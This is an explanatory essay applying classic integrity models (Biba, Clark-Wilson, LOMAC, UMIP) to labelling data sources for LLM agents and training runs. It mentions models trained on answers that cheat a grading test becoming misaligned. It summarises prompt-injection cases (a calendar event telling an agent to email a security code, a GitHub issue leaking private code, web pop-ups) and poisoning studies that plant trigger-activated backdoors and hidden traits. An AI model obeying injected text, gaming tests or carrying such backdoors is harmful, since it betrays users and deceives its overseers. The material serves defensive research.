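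Even so, enclawed includes several of Clark and Wilson's mechanisms. It keeps an append-only log, as C4 requires, and its strict version loads only software modules that an approved party has signed. Metere credits Clark and Wilson with inspiring its rollback buffer, which stores a way to undo each reversible action until the buffer runs out of space. The buffer is a weaker safeguard than theirs, because a certified procedure never makes the bad change, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to undo.

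Metere's verdict is reasonable for an assistant that only talks, but Metere also warns in the same paper that an assistant connected to an electric door or a vehicle controller can turn a mistake in a chat into physical harm. An assistant that can pay bills changes a ledger, which can be valid or invalid whether or not the request arrived by chat. Other designers have kept the older ideas for such cases. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) names one of them in its title. *Provable Authority* (2026) applies separation of duties and well-formed transactions to payments, and ties each approval to the exact amount and payee. This fills a gap in the access triple, which establishes that Dan may run "pay invoice" but not that the system made the payment he saw on the screen.

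## What happened when the models were built into real systems

Few working systems have enforced either model as written. In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006) observed that most systems in widespread use did not check whether untrusted programs could influence trusted ones. They explained that the models date from a time when security researchers expected thorough program analysis to be available soon, but it never was. Engineers who implemented the models had to decide how much protection to give up to keep existing software running.

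### Lipner's labels for a company

In 1982 Steven Lipner proposed using military-style labels in an ordinary company. The labels were meant to let clerks use the company's programs but not write their own, and to let programmers develop new programs without access to live data.

His design combined Biba's integrity levels with the older secrecy labels. Secrecy categories separated development from production, so a programmer could not read live accounts. The integrity levels ranked system programs highest, production programs next, and the data that clerks entered lowest. A clerk working at the lowest level could run the payroll program but not alter it.

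The fixed labels could not handle moving a finished program from development into production, because the program's label has to change. Lipner gave a system controller the power to relabel programs and wanted every such move audited. Later designers also had to make exceptions for installing software.

### Demotion on Linux

Tim Fraser of NAI Labs built the low-water mark into Linux as an add-on module called LOMAC. In *LWM*, a message to a developers' mailing list, Fraser (2000) explained that he had wanted compatibility first and quality of protection second.

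LOMAC has two integrity levels: high for system programs and their settings, and low for ordinary users' files and all network connections. Demotion applies even to root, the administrator account that can normally do anything, so an attacker who takes over a web server and gets a root shell still cannot replace the system's programs.

Users do not have to configure LOMAC. Its 25 built-in rules assign integrity levels to files according to where they are stored (Fraser, 2001). An ordinary user's session drops to low integrity at login because it reads that user's settings file, which is low. The administrator's settings file is high, so the administrator's session stays high. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it. The scientist was using the machine only lightly and did not notice for 11 days. Compiling the Linux kernel took 3.1% longer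 with LOMAC running, but the rate at which the system could launch programs fell by 16.4%.

Demoting a program in the middle of a job caused more trouble. Linux users often connect programs with a pipe, which feeds one program's output into the next. Fraser would list the running processes from a high-integrity session and pipe the list into a viewer. When the listing program read low-integrity system data, LOMAC demoted it to low integrity. The pipe was still high, so LOMAC blocked the program from writing to it, and the viewer showed nothing. In this kind of failure, called self-revocation, a program loses a right because of something it read earlier, then fails in a way its programmer never planned for.

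Fraser's fix treated all the programs in one job as a single subject, so they are demoted together and can still use the pipe between them. It worked for commands that people typed but had problems with some scheduled jobs. A later fix, *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, tracks the actual flow of information between programs. If a demotion would cause a later write to fail, the system refuses to open the low-integrity file. Programs can usually cope with a file that will not open, but in those cases the system is enforcing strict integrity instead of the low-water mark policy.

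Some essential programs do what LOMAC is meant to prevent. One changes the computer's network settings on instructions from a remote server, and another copies messages from low-integrity programs into the protected system log. Fraser exempted both from demotion. He also exempted the remote-login program, so administrators could work remotely, and a tool for copying downloaded updates into the protected area. If an attacker took over one of these programs while it was running at high integrity, LOMAC would not stop the attacker from damaging the system.

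A process could bypass LOMAC by mapping a file into memory and changing it there. All servers ran at the low integrity level, so a compromised one could still destroy users' files or shut down another server. Fraser noted that Lipner's categories might separate the servers, but had not tried them. An earlier version with three levels protected more of the users' files, but Fraser dropped it because people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels.

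FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, later offered both of Biba's main policies as modules. Its mac_biba module applies strict integrity with fixed levels, and has a special label, treated as equal to every other, for programs and files that should be exempt from the policy. Its mac_lomac module uses demotion. According to DragonFly BSD's manual page *mac_lomac.4*, mac_lomac can start a program at a lower level and still let it rise again, whereas Fraser's Linux version never raised a process.

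### Windows keeps half of Biba

Windows Vista, released in 2007, brought integrity levels to home computers. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes four levels: Low, Medium, High and System. Critical system files are at System, Internet Explorer runs at Low, and most other things are at Medium. By default, a program cannot write to anything above its own level. Microsoft dropped the matching rule against reading anything below that level.

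Windows closely resembles Biba's ring policy. Integrity levels are fixed, and programs can read data at any level but can't write to a higher one. Windows also doesn't require anyone to check that programs validate what they read. Suppose the browser saves a malicious document, and a word processor running at Medium opens it. The word processor stays at Medium, so if the document exploits a flaw in it, the attacker can change the user's other documents. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, the word processor would have dropped to Low when it opened the file.

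The rule does limit the damage from an attack on the browser itself. Malicious code running inside the browser can't alter system files, although Anderson notes that it can still read most files on the computer. Even this limited protection broke some programs. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* describes a compatibility mode that redirects a blocked write to a low-integrity folder, so the program can continue as if the write had succeeded.

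### Clark-Wilson in accounts, databases and Unix

Accountants already practised much of what Clark and Wilson recommended, but participants at the 1987 workshop pointed out a practical problem with integrity verification procedures. In a busy system some transactions are always half finished, so the books may never balance. According to NIST, the group recommended taking a series of snapshots. An auditor sets aside the unfinished items in one snapshot and checks that later ones account for them.

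Commercial databases offer similar controls under other names. A database transaction makes all of its changes or none. Constraints reject records that break a stated rule, such as a payment with no matching order. A stored procedure is a program kept inside the database. An administrator can let Dan, the clerk who pays invoices, run the "pay invoice" procedure without letting him edit the ledger directly. Such a permission is close to an access triple. Administrators remain the weak point because they can usually edit the ledger by hand, which rule E1 forbids, or approve a procedure and then run it, which rule E4 forbids.

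Ordinary Unix permissions can also imitate the triple, as Timothy Polk of NIST showed in 1993. The ledger belongs to an account that nobody can log in to. The "Pay invoice" program runs with that account's rights no matter who starts it, and only members of one group may start it. If Dan belongs to the group, he can change the ledger, but only through that program. If another clerk must use the same program on a different ledger, the firm needs a second copy with its own account. The root user can also bypass all of these restrictions.

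At the workshop, Earl Boebert of Honeywell showed how LOCK, a secure computer then in development, could enforce the triples directly. LOCK sorts data into types and programs into domains, and a table lists which domains may use which types. Two other participants presented designs for other high-security systems, and NIST reports that all three handled the triples without difficulty. All three designs were built on a strong reference monitor. Without one, an employee could use a system repair tool to change data without using a certified procedure. Overall, the participants judged the Clark-Wilson model "a useful first approximation" that needed much more work.

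A triple also does not record how a program came to be running. Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, give the example of a Linux command that loads new code into the kernel. Administrators need this command, so the permissions must let root run it. An attacker could take over a file server that runs as root, open a shell from it and run the command. Each step may be legitimate on its own, since some servers do start shells and administrators do load kernel code. The user and the program are the same as in the legitimate case. Only the earlier contact with the network distinguishes the attack, and the low-water mark records this kind of history.

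### Marking the inputs that need a filter

Clark and Wilson asked for proof that each trusted program is correct, including how it handles all its inputs. Shankar and colleagues argued that controlling what flows into a program is separate from proving the program correct, and easier. Their weaker model, CW-Lite, keeps the input controls but doesn't require the proof.

In CW-Lite, an interface is a place in a program where it opens a file, a network connection or some other source of input. A program filters an interface if it either discards bad input arriving there or turns it into something safe. Suppose information can flow from subject a to subject s through interface I. Each model then has its own condition:

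- Biba's strict integrity: il(a) ≥ il(s).
- Clark-Wilson: s filters I.
- CW-Lite: il(a) ≥ il(s), or s filters I.

Clark and Wilson required a program to filter its settings even when it read them from a protected file, because a programmer cannot know in advance which inputs will be trustworthy on someone else's computer. Shankar and colleagues got this information from the computer's own access rules, so they did not require a filter for settings in a protected file.

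The CW-Lite implementation used SELinux, a Linux security module from the US National Security Agency that uses types and domains, as LOCK does. SELinux's base policy had over 5,000 rules, too many to check by hand. A programmer marks each filtering interface in the code, and SELinux lets the trusted program open low-integrity sources only at the marked places. An analysis tool then checks whether any untrusted program can write something the trusted program is allowed to read outside those places. If none can, the trusted program satisfies CW-Lite.

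The researchers tested this on OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program whose developers had already split it into privileged and unprivileged parts. The standard rules let the privileged parts read from terminals that 200 kinds of untrusted process could write to, although only the unprivileged part needed that access. The researchers removed other software that caused some of the conflicts, such as an older remote-login program. OpenSSH needed three of the 15 remaining permissions, which covered new network connections, the user's terminal, and requests from its own unprivileged part. The others were mistakes in the rules or served features the researchers did not want.

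Three interfaces are few enough to examine closely, but CW-Lite does not require it. The mark in the code is only the programmer's promise that a filter exists. Shankar and colleagues state that their method can show that nobody forgot a filter, but not that the filter works. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 requires certification that it does. CW-Lite reduces that work by identifying the interfaces that need certification.

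### Seventeen programs with exceptions

Li and colleagues designed their system, UMIP, for administrators who are not security experts. Like LOMAC, it gives each process a high or low level and demotes a process that reads from the network or from a contaminated file. It differs from LOMAC mainly in how it labels files and makes exceptions.

UMIP protects any file that the existing Linux permissions do not let everyone write to. A separate mark records whether a low-integrity process has written to the file. The system log, for example, is both protected and contaminated, so low-integrity processes need special permission to change it, and any process that reads it may drop to low integrity. Biba's relabelling variant used a single label for both protection and contamination.

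UMIP's exceptions are narrower than LOMAC's. The remote-login program keeps its high integrity level when it receives network traffic, but still drops to low integrity if it reads a contaminated file. Other programs drop when they receive network traffic, but keep a few listed rights. A file server, for instance, may still read the password file and write to its own log. If an attacker uses the file server to start a shell, the shell does not inherit those rights.

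Li and colleagues ran UMIP for several months on a server that their research group used. Their sample policy grants exceptions to 17 programs. Four may keep their high level after certain risky reads: the remote-login program, the software updater, a text editor and a command that displays files. The other 13 have only specific extra rights, such as access to a mail folder or permission to set the clock.

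The researchers tested the protection by giving a simulated attacker a root shell over the network. Without UMIP, the attacker could install two well-known rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence) and steal the password file. With UMIP running, the attacker could do neither, and also failed to alter a user's web pages. Most operations slowed by 5% or less, though simple file reads took 18% longer. The tests did not cover an attacker who exploits one of the exceptions. Someone who took over the file server's process could still read the password file, and a flaw in the remote-login program could expose the whole machine.

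### Who may decide to endorse

All of these systems need some form of endorsement, the deliberate and authorised raising of data to a higher integrity level. Without it, nobody could install a downloaded update. LOMAC and UMIP each provide a tool for this that works only when a high-integrity process runs it, so a low-integrity process cannot use it to promote its own files.

In 2017, Ethan Cecchetti, Andrew Myers and Owen Arden turned this precaution into a formal rule for programs, which they called nonmalleable information flow. Part of the rule is that untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse it. If a program checks a low-integrity value to decide which branch of its code to run, it may not endorse anything to a high level within that branch. A compiler can enforce this before the program runs by tracking the integrity of every value that affects which instruction comes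 next.

The rule also covers a subtler attack. Suppose Bob cannot read Alice's bid in a sealed-bid auction but can refer to it, and submits "Alice's bid plus one dollar". If the auction program endorses this as a valid bid, Bob wins without learning the amount. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden therefore allowed a program to endorse data only if the party who supplied it could have read it. They called this transparent endorsement, and proved that a program that passes their compiler checks obeys the full rule.

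This protects the decision to endorse from interference, but an administrator whom no one influenced may still approve a bad update.

### Weaknesses that kept returning

Label creep has also appeared in secrecy systems. Workstations for intelligence analysts once used labels that rose as a document absorbed more secret material. Anderson reports that the labels rose too far and too fast if the system tracked them correctly, and that some information leaked if they rose more slowly. LOMAC limits the problem by never changing a file's level, and UMIP limits it by letting an administrator clear a file's contamination mark. The only way either system helps a long-running process that has to keep reading from the network is by exempting it.

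The list of exempt programs has not become shorter, but exemptions now allow less. Fraser named four exempt programs for LOMAC, and UMIP's policy had 17, partly because it covered a server with many services and recorded narrower permissions. Each newly installed service may need another entry. Li and colleagues admit that UMIP assumes the exempt programs behave well, and they recommend using CW-Lite to examine those programs' code.

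Integrity levels measure where data came from, not whether it is true, and no one has fixed this. UMIP's software updater keeps its high integrity level while it downloads packages, so the system would fully trust a harmful package from the official source. The workshop discussed a partial remedy from accounting. Auditors write to the other party in a transaction to ask whether the records match, which works only if someone outside the system knows the answer.

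CW-Lite reduces the amount of code that needs certification, but certifying that code still takes a lot of work. Shankar and colleagues suggested that proving the filters correct might become practical if programmers could choose only from a limited set of filter types.

Separation of duty fails if the people involved conspire. The workshop suggested making this harder by dividing a task among more people, assigning the parts at random, rotating staff, and limiting the value that any one person controls. Random assignment keeps a dishonest employee from knowing in advance whom to recruit, but it offers no protection if everyone who might be chosen is already part of the fraud.

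## Assigning integrity levels to sources

The Biba and Clark-Wilson rules both depend on labels that someone has already assigned. If a hostile web page has a high integrity label, the reference monitor will apply its rules correctly and still let the page through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treats the initial assignment of labels as part of the trusted base of any labelling scheme, and reports that every system it surveyed left this assignment under-specified.

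### Grading the source or grading the text

Judging whether each text looks safe is an unreliable way to assign integrity levels, because the sender controls the text. If a classifier marks an email as trusted when it finds no suspicious instructions, a sender who learns what the classifier accepts can write an email that gets the trusted label. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls this a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text, while defenders keep deciding how many harmless messages they can accept blocking.

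Labelling by channel relies on facts that the attacker can't simply write, such as which account posted a message or who has permission to edit a file. Where several people can write to a channel c, the safe choice is the level of the least trusted writer:

il(c) = min { il(w) : w can write to c }.

A company wiki that only employees can edit gets the employees' integrity level. If the company lets the public edit it, its level drops to that of open web text.

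In *Kairos* (2026), a security layer for agents, a policy written in advance lists the trusted places and people, and each incoming item takes the label of its source. Nothing the agent writes can add to the set of trusted values. Otherwise an injected instruction could get the agent to mark the attacker's account number as trusted.

Channel labels give a stranger's honest bug report the same integrity level as an attacker's, and they can't detect a false statement from a trusted colleague. A content filter can help if it is only allowed to lower labels, because an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond the level the channel already had.

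### GitHub's scale of authors and approvals

GitHub, which hosts code for software projects, labels by channel in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on chores such as sorting bug reports. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, or propose a code change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge into the main version. The documentation from GitHub lists five levels, from highest to lowest:

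- **Merged:** pull requests that maintainers have merged, and all code changes in the main version, whoever wrote them.
- **Approved:** content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, everything in a private repository, and the output of certain bots.
- **Unapproved:** content from outside contributors, including first-time ones.
- **None:** content from everyone else.
- **Blocked:** content from users on a block list.

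Whoever sets up a workflow chooses a minimum integrity level. A gateway removes every item below that level before it reaches the model, and logs the removal. This is close to Biba's strict integrity, because the agent never reads below the chosen level. Public repositories have a default minimum of "approved", and private ones have none.

The top level depends on what the maintainers did with an item, while the next three depend mainly on who wrote it. A stranger's code can therefore reach the top level if a maintainer endorses it by merging it. Maintainers can also raise a single issue to "approved" by attaching a tag they have chosen for this or, if they turn the feature on, by reacting with a thumbs-up. Refusals override approvals. A refusal tag lowers an item to "none" even if its author is on the trusted list, and nothing can promote a blocked user's content.

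GitHub Next separates labelling from enforcement. A program called a guard interprets GitHub concepts, such as merged pull requests, and attaches the labels. The reference monitor only compares labels, so a developer can add another data source, such as a company's task tracker, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor.

The scale grades a message by who posted it, but someone else may have written the text. Dependabot, one of the trusted bots, proposes updates to the outside software a project uses, and its proposals quote release notes that outsiders wrote. An employee who copies a web page into a private repository likewise turns it into "approved" content. Projects may also face pressure to lower the minimum integrity level. In GitHub's example of an agent that maintains a repository, the workflow lowers it to "unapproved" so that the agent can read issues from outside contributors.

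### Eight sources on one scale

*Trident* (2026), another design for securing agents, uses only two labels, trusted and untrusted, for simplicity. An extra level is worthwhile only if some rule treats it differently from the levels next to it. GitHub's levels mostly meet this test, because a workflow that edits code can require merged content while one that sorts bug reports can accept content of much lower integrity. Extra levels can also make a system harder to use. Fraser dropped a third level from LOMAC when it forced people to run separate text editors.

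Someone also has to maintain the labels. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. None let users label data by trust, though 15 asked users to approve individual actions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between labeling and how users think, and to the effort involved. This is a reason to have tool builders and system operators maintain the labels.

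The table below uses three integrity levels. Level 3 is for people the organisation is responsible for, level 2 is for identified outsiders under contract, and level 1 is for anyone else and for sources of unknown origin.

| Source | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-written examples | 3 | A named employee wrote them, and a colleague can review them |
| Licensed text | 2 | The supplier is known and bound by contract, but may not have checked every page |
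| Open web text | 1 | Anyone can publish it, including someone who wants to poison a model |
| Another model's output | 1 | The model may repeat an instruction it read or invent a fact |
| User prompt | 3 for that user's task; 1 as training data | The user may direct the task, but anyone can open an account |
| Internal calendar | 3 for staff entries; 1 for outside invitations | The calendar records who created each entry |
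| Public issue | 1 | Anyone can post one |
| Tool result | The level of whatever the tool read; 1 if unknown | Fetching a text does not make it more trustworthy |

The user prompt has two levels because trust depends on what the data will influence. A bank customer may decide where their own money goes, but should not influence how the bank's model treats other customers. A system can represent this with Biba's compartments by giving the customer level 3 only within the compartment for their account.

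A calendar can contain malicious instructions even though it may look like a safe internal source. In one AgentDojo test case, the description of an event hides an instruction for the agent to email a Facebook security code to an outsider. The small model in the *Adaptive Evaluation* experiment read the instruction and ignored it, but a source's integrity label should not depend on the model ignoring such instructions.

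Noma Security found that an attacker could extract private code through GitHub's Agentic Workflows by posting a single crafted issue in a public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

### Fields inside a message

A single integrity label for a whole message has to be as low as the label its least trustworthy part would get. For example, a company's mail server may check which domain sent an email and record the result. The company's own software produced that record, but the sender wrote the body and the display name above it. If the whole email carries one low label, the agent can't treat the record of the sending domain as reliable.

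Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to label each field of a tool result separately. The labels travel with the result, and each one names the field it covers. A label also covers everything nested inside its field, so a programmer doesn't have to mark every value. But in GitHub's own connector, Microsoft and GitHub have so far labeled each result only as a whole. The connector marks issues and files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted.

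Even an accurate field can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent searches a mailbox for the latest invoice and copies the sender's address. An attacker can make the search return a particular email by putting the right words in its body. The mail server recorded the address correctly, but the attacker chose which address the agent received. *Trident* therefore does not trust the address based on the mail server's record alone.

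### Labelling the parts of a web page

Web pages are harder because their parts often lack reliable labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the size of the labelled unit as an open problem and suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. But a shop's page mixes its own buttons with strangers' reviews and outside advertisements.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of a web page into four origins: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. It sorts them with a language model, which brings back the danger that an attacker's text will influence its own label. *Prismata* reduces this danger by controlling the order in which the model reads the page.

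A web page is a tree of nested elements. For example, a review section contains reviews, each of which may contain a "reply" button. Prismata starts at the top of the tree and shows the model one element at a time, together with the elements that enclose it. The model labels the element, and the program locks the label before revealing what is inside. No element can receive more trust than the one that encloses it. If a heading or a name in the page's code indicates user content, such as "Customer Reviews", the program labels the whole section as user content without showing the model the reviews. A review therefore can't change its own label by claiming to be an official notice from the shop.

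Villa and colleagues took this order from Biba's rule against reading down. They add a second check, which asks whether the user's task needs a given button. The model making this decision sees only the task and the path from the top of the page to that button, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence it. Each element e gets the lower of the two permissions:

cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_biba(e)).

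To influence both decisions, an attacker needs text that sits above a useful button and has no warning sign before it. Villa and colleagues looked for this combination in 5,664 pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 pieces had anything below them that an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier warning sign. In 79 of the 94 cases, the element below was an ordinary link, which should not change anything on a well-built site. That leaves 15 cases, though language models annotated the pages and may have missed some.

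Prismata reduced the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Villa and colleagues also had an expert label 20 pages by hand, which took about an hour per page. For each of the six labelling models they tried, the expert would have admitted more than 93% of the elements the model admitted. They acknowledge that such an average does not describe the worst case, since one wrong label on an important button could let an attack through. Prismata also doesn't stop a fake review from persuading an agent to buy a bad product when the task requires reading reviews.

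### What a signature proves

Data files often pass through many hands before training, so the server that delivered a file may be poor evidence of who made it. A digital signature is better evidence. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the contents are true or harmless, because someone who poisons a file can also sign it.

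Content Credentials apply the same idea to images, video, audio and documents by attaching a signed history to each one. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind the standard, explains that the credentials establish only that the history is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. The history may also be incomplete, because someone can edit a file without updating its history. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, certified authorities decide which trust signals count as valid. A developer who relies on the credentials therefore also relies on those authorities.

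Most web text has no signature. Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, point out that an ordinary secure web connection protects data on its way to the reader but does not sign it, so a patient who downloads a health record and offers it for training can't prove the record is genuine. Juels and Koushanfar propose using secure hardware or cryptographic proofs to show that the record came from the hospital's website, without any change to the site. This would keep out invented records, but a wrong diagnosis in a genuine record would still get through.

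An attack in May 2026 showed that malicious packages can carry valid signatures when the publisher's own systems are compromised. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) recounts that the attacker proposed a change to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and an unsafe setting caused the proposed code to run automatically. The code planted files in a storage area that the official release process later used. When that process ran, the planted code stole its publishing credential and released 84 malicious package files, each with a valid signed record naming the correct repository and release process. SLSA, a project that sets standards for such records, argues that stricter isolation between builds would have blocked this route, but adds that isolation does not show that source code was written in good faith.

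A signature can justify giving a file its publisher's integrity level, but not a higher one. That level must drop if the publisher loses control of its signing key or release process.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

Users can defeat a labelling scheme without meaning to. If a stranger persuades someone to paste a paragraph into a chat, the paragraph gets level 3 because it arrives through the user's channel. *Adaptive Evaluation* credits Simon Willison with identifying this problem. A chat program could give pasted passages and uploaded files a lower level than typed text, but this wouldn't catch hostile text that the user retypes.

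An attacker who takes over a trusted account inherits its integrity label. GitHub Next concedes that comments from a compromised maintainer's account would still count as "approved". Accepting only merged content helps only if the project requires a second person to review each change, because otherwise the attacker can use the stolen account to merge their own changes.

Developers sometimes forget to label tools. If the system treats unlabelled output as trusted, the mistake may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds. If it treats the output as untrusted, the agent refuses some legitimate work, which gives developers a reason to add the missing label. *APPA* (2026), a labelling system designed to work with partly labelled tools, treats output as untrusted when it cannot resolve the source. Microsoft has published conflicting defaults for FIDES, its labelling system for agents. *Stop prompt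 injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the default for an unlabelled tool as trusted, while Microsoft's documentation gives it as untrusted.

Some missing labels can be filled in automatically. A tool's developer can declare whether it interacts with the outside world, and Microsoft suggests marking the results of such tools as untrusted. However, whoever deploys the agent must first decide whether to trust the developer.

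## Deciding which data may influence training

Biba's rules for reading and writing apply to a training run, which reads documents and writes weights. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of open web text at level 1, 50 billion tokens of licensed text at level 2, and 100 million tokens of staff-written examples at level 3. The developer wants level 3 weights so that an agent running them can pay bills.

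### Why the weights end up at web level

Under strict integrity, only a level 3 run may write level 3 weights. That run may not read anything below level 3, so it cannot train on the web text or the licensed text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per weight. The staff-written examples are therefore enough for a model with 5 million weights, but even a small assistant has hundreds of times as many.

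The low-water mark lets the run read everything, but the run falls to level 1 at the first web page. The weights W that it then writes can be no higher:

il(W) ≤ min(1, 2, 3) = 1.

The proportions make no difference. A single web page among a trillion tokens of staff-written text would have the same effect.

Fine-tuning can't repair this. A new run starts at level 3 and reads only staff-written examples, but it also has to read the weights it is meant to improve. For the new weights W′,

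il(W′) ≤ min(il(W), il(examples)) = min(1, 3) = 1.

Further rounds give the same result, because the old weights are always an input. The developer could train on the staff-written examples first and save a copy before using any web text. That copy would be at level 3, but it would have been trained only on the examples.

Biba counted execution as observation, so an agent observes its own weights before it receives any message. Under strict integrity, a level 3 agent may not run W′. Under the low-water mark, the agent drops to level 1, the level of W′, as it starts, so it can't make payments even if it has received no messages. Restarting an ordinary program restores its level, but restarting the agent loads the same weights and lowers its level again.

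Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) reach the corresponding result for secrecy in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*. They label each document with the set of people who may read it. If a company fine-tunes one model on all its documents, only people with access to every document can safely use the model, and there may be none. Letting others use it is declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a secrecy label. Wutschitz and colleagues allow this if the training used differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one contributor can affect the weights. Endorsing weights to a higher integrity level would similarly require a limit on how much a level 1 document can affect them.

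Without such a limit, the developer has two options, and neither raises the label. One is to admit lower-grade data only at stages where it can do less harm, for example by using web text in pretraining and only staff-written examples in fine-tuning. An attacker who can only publish web pages must then plant something that survives all the later training. The other is to accept level 1 weights and rely on a monitor outside the model to decide what an agent running them may do. Grading data makes sense only if the grades track real risk, and admitting it by stage also requires that the harm differ between stages.

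### A fixed number of documents

The 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite is evidence against replacing Biba's minimum with a more lenient average. If 99.9% of the training text were honest, an average would put the weights close to the level of honest text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per weight. The other half, which had 600 million or 2 billion weights, received half or double that.

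The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

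The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. The same pattern appeared when an 8-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly at all on whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

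The lowest integrity level among the sources, which Biba uses, is therefore a better guide than the average. It exaggerates the danger of a single page, but someone who can publish one page can usually publish 250. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

The study leaves open whether such a small number would be enough for a more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish, and it didn't test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Separately, the researchers gave a 6.9-billion-weight model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. This gives some support to using web text early and trusted text late, but Souly and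 colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning as inconclusive.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass a trait from one model to another without any sign that a reader would notice, so a developer can't safely raise a document's integrity level just by reading it and finding nothing wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted one model, the teacher, to show a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the student inherited the preference, although nothing in the lists referred to owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human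 inspection.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect in natural language, using faithful paraphrases instead of numbers. A teacher model's preference for dolphins increased the student's by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The paper concludes that filtering by content appears insufficient, but that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data might still work.

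*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) turned the effect into a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. The attack could also plant behaviour that a password triggers.

Labelling data by source means no one has to find the pattern. By Biba's theorem, the lists can't have a higher integrity level than the teacher that wrote them. If the teacher's weights are at web level (level 1), so are the lists, even though they contain only digits. Likewise, if an employee drafts training examples with a chatbot, the examples fall from level 3 to the chatbot's level. The label doesn't show whether a teacher is harmful, so someone still has to test the teacher.

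Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it between models that started from the same weights, as when a developer trains a new model on the output of an earlier version. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that later work passed traits between different model designs using natural language, and that most of the original attempts may have failed because they used number lists. Draganov and colleagues say their attack works regardless of which model produced the data and which trains on it.

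*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the danger is smaller in pretraining, which changes all the weights.

### Clean data that activates poison

Another way to judge a supplier's data is to fine-tune a test model on it and look for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) showed that such a test can miss a backdoor. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts that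 mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Nor did the student simply need more poison. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German. Clarke and colleagues found the same kind of effect in three other settings:

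| Poisoned data | Clean data added | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names | Bird names still in use | Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading test | Ordinary answers to similar tasks | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | The same digits without the patch, labelled correctly | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

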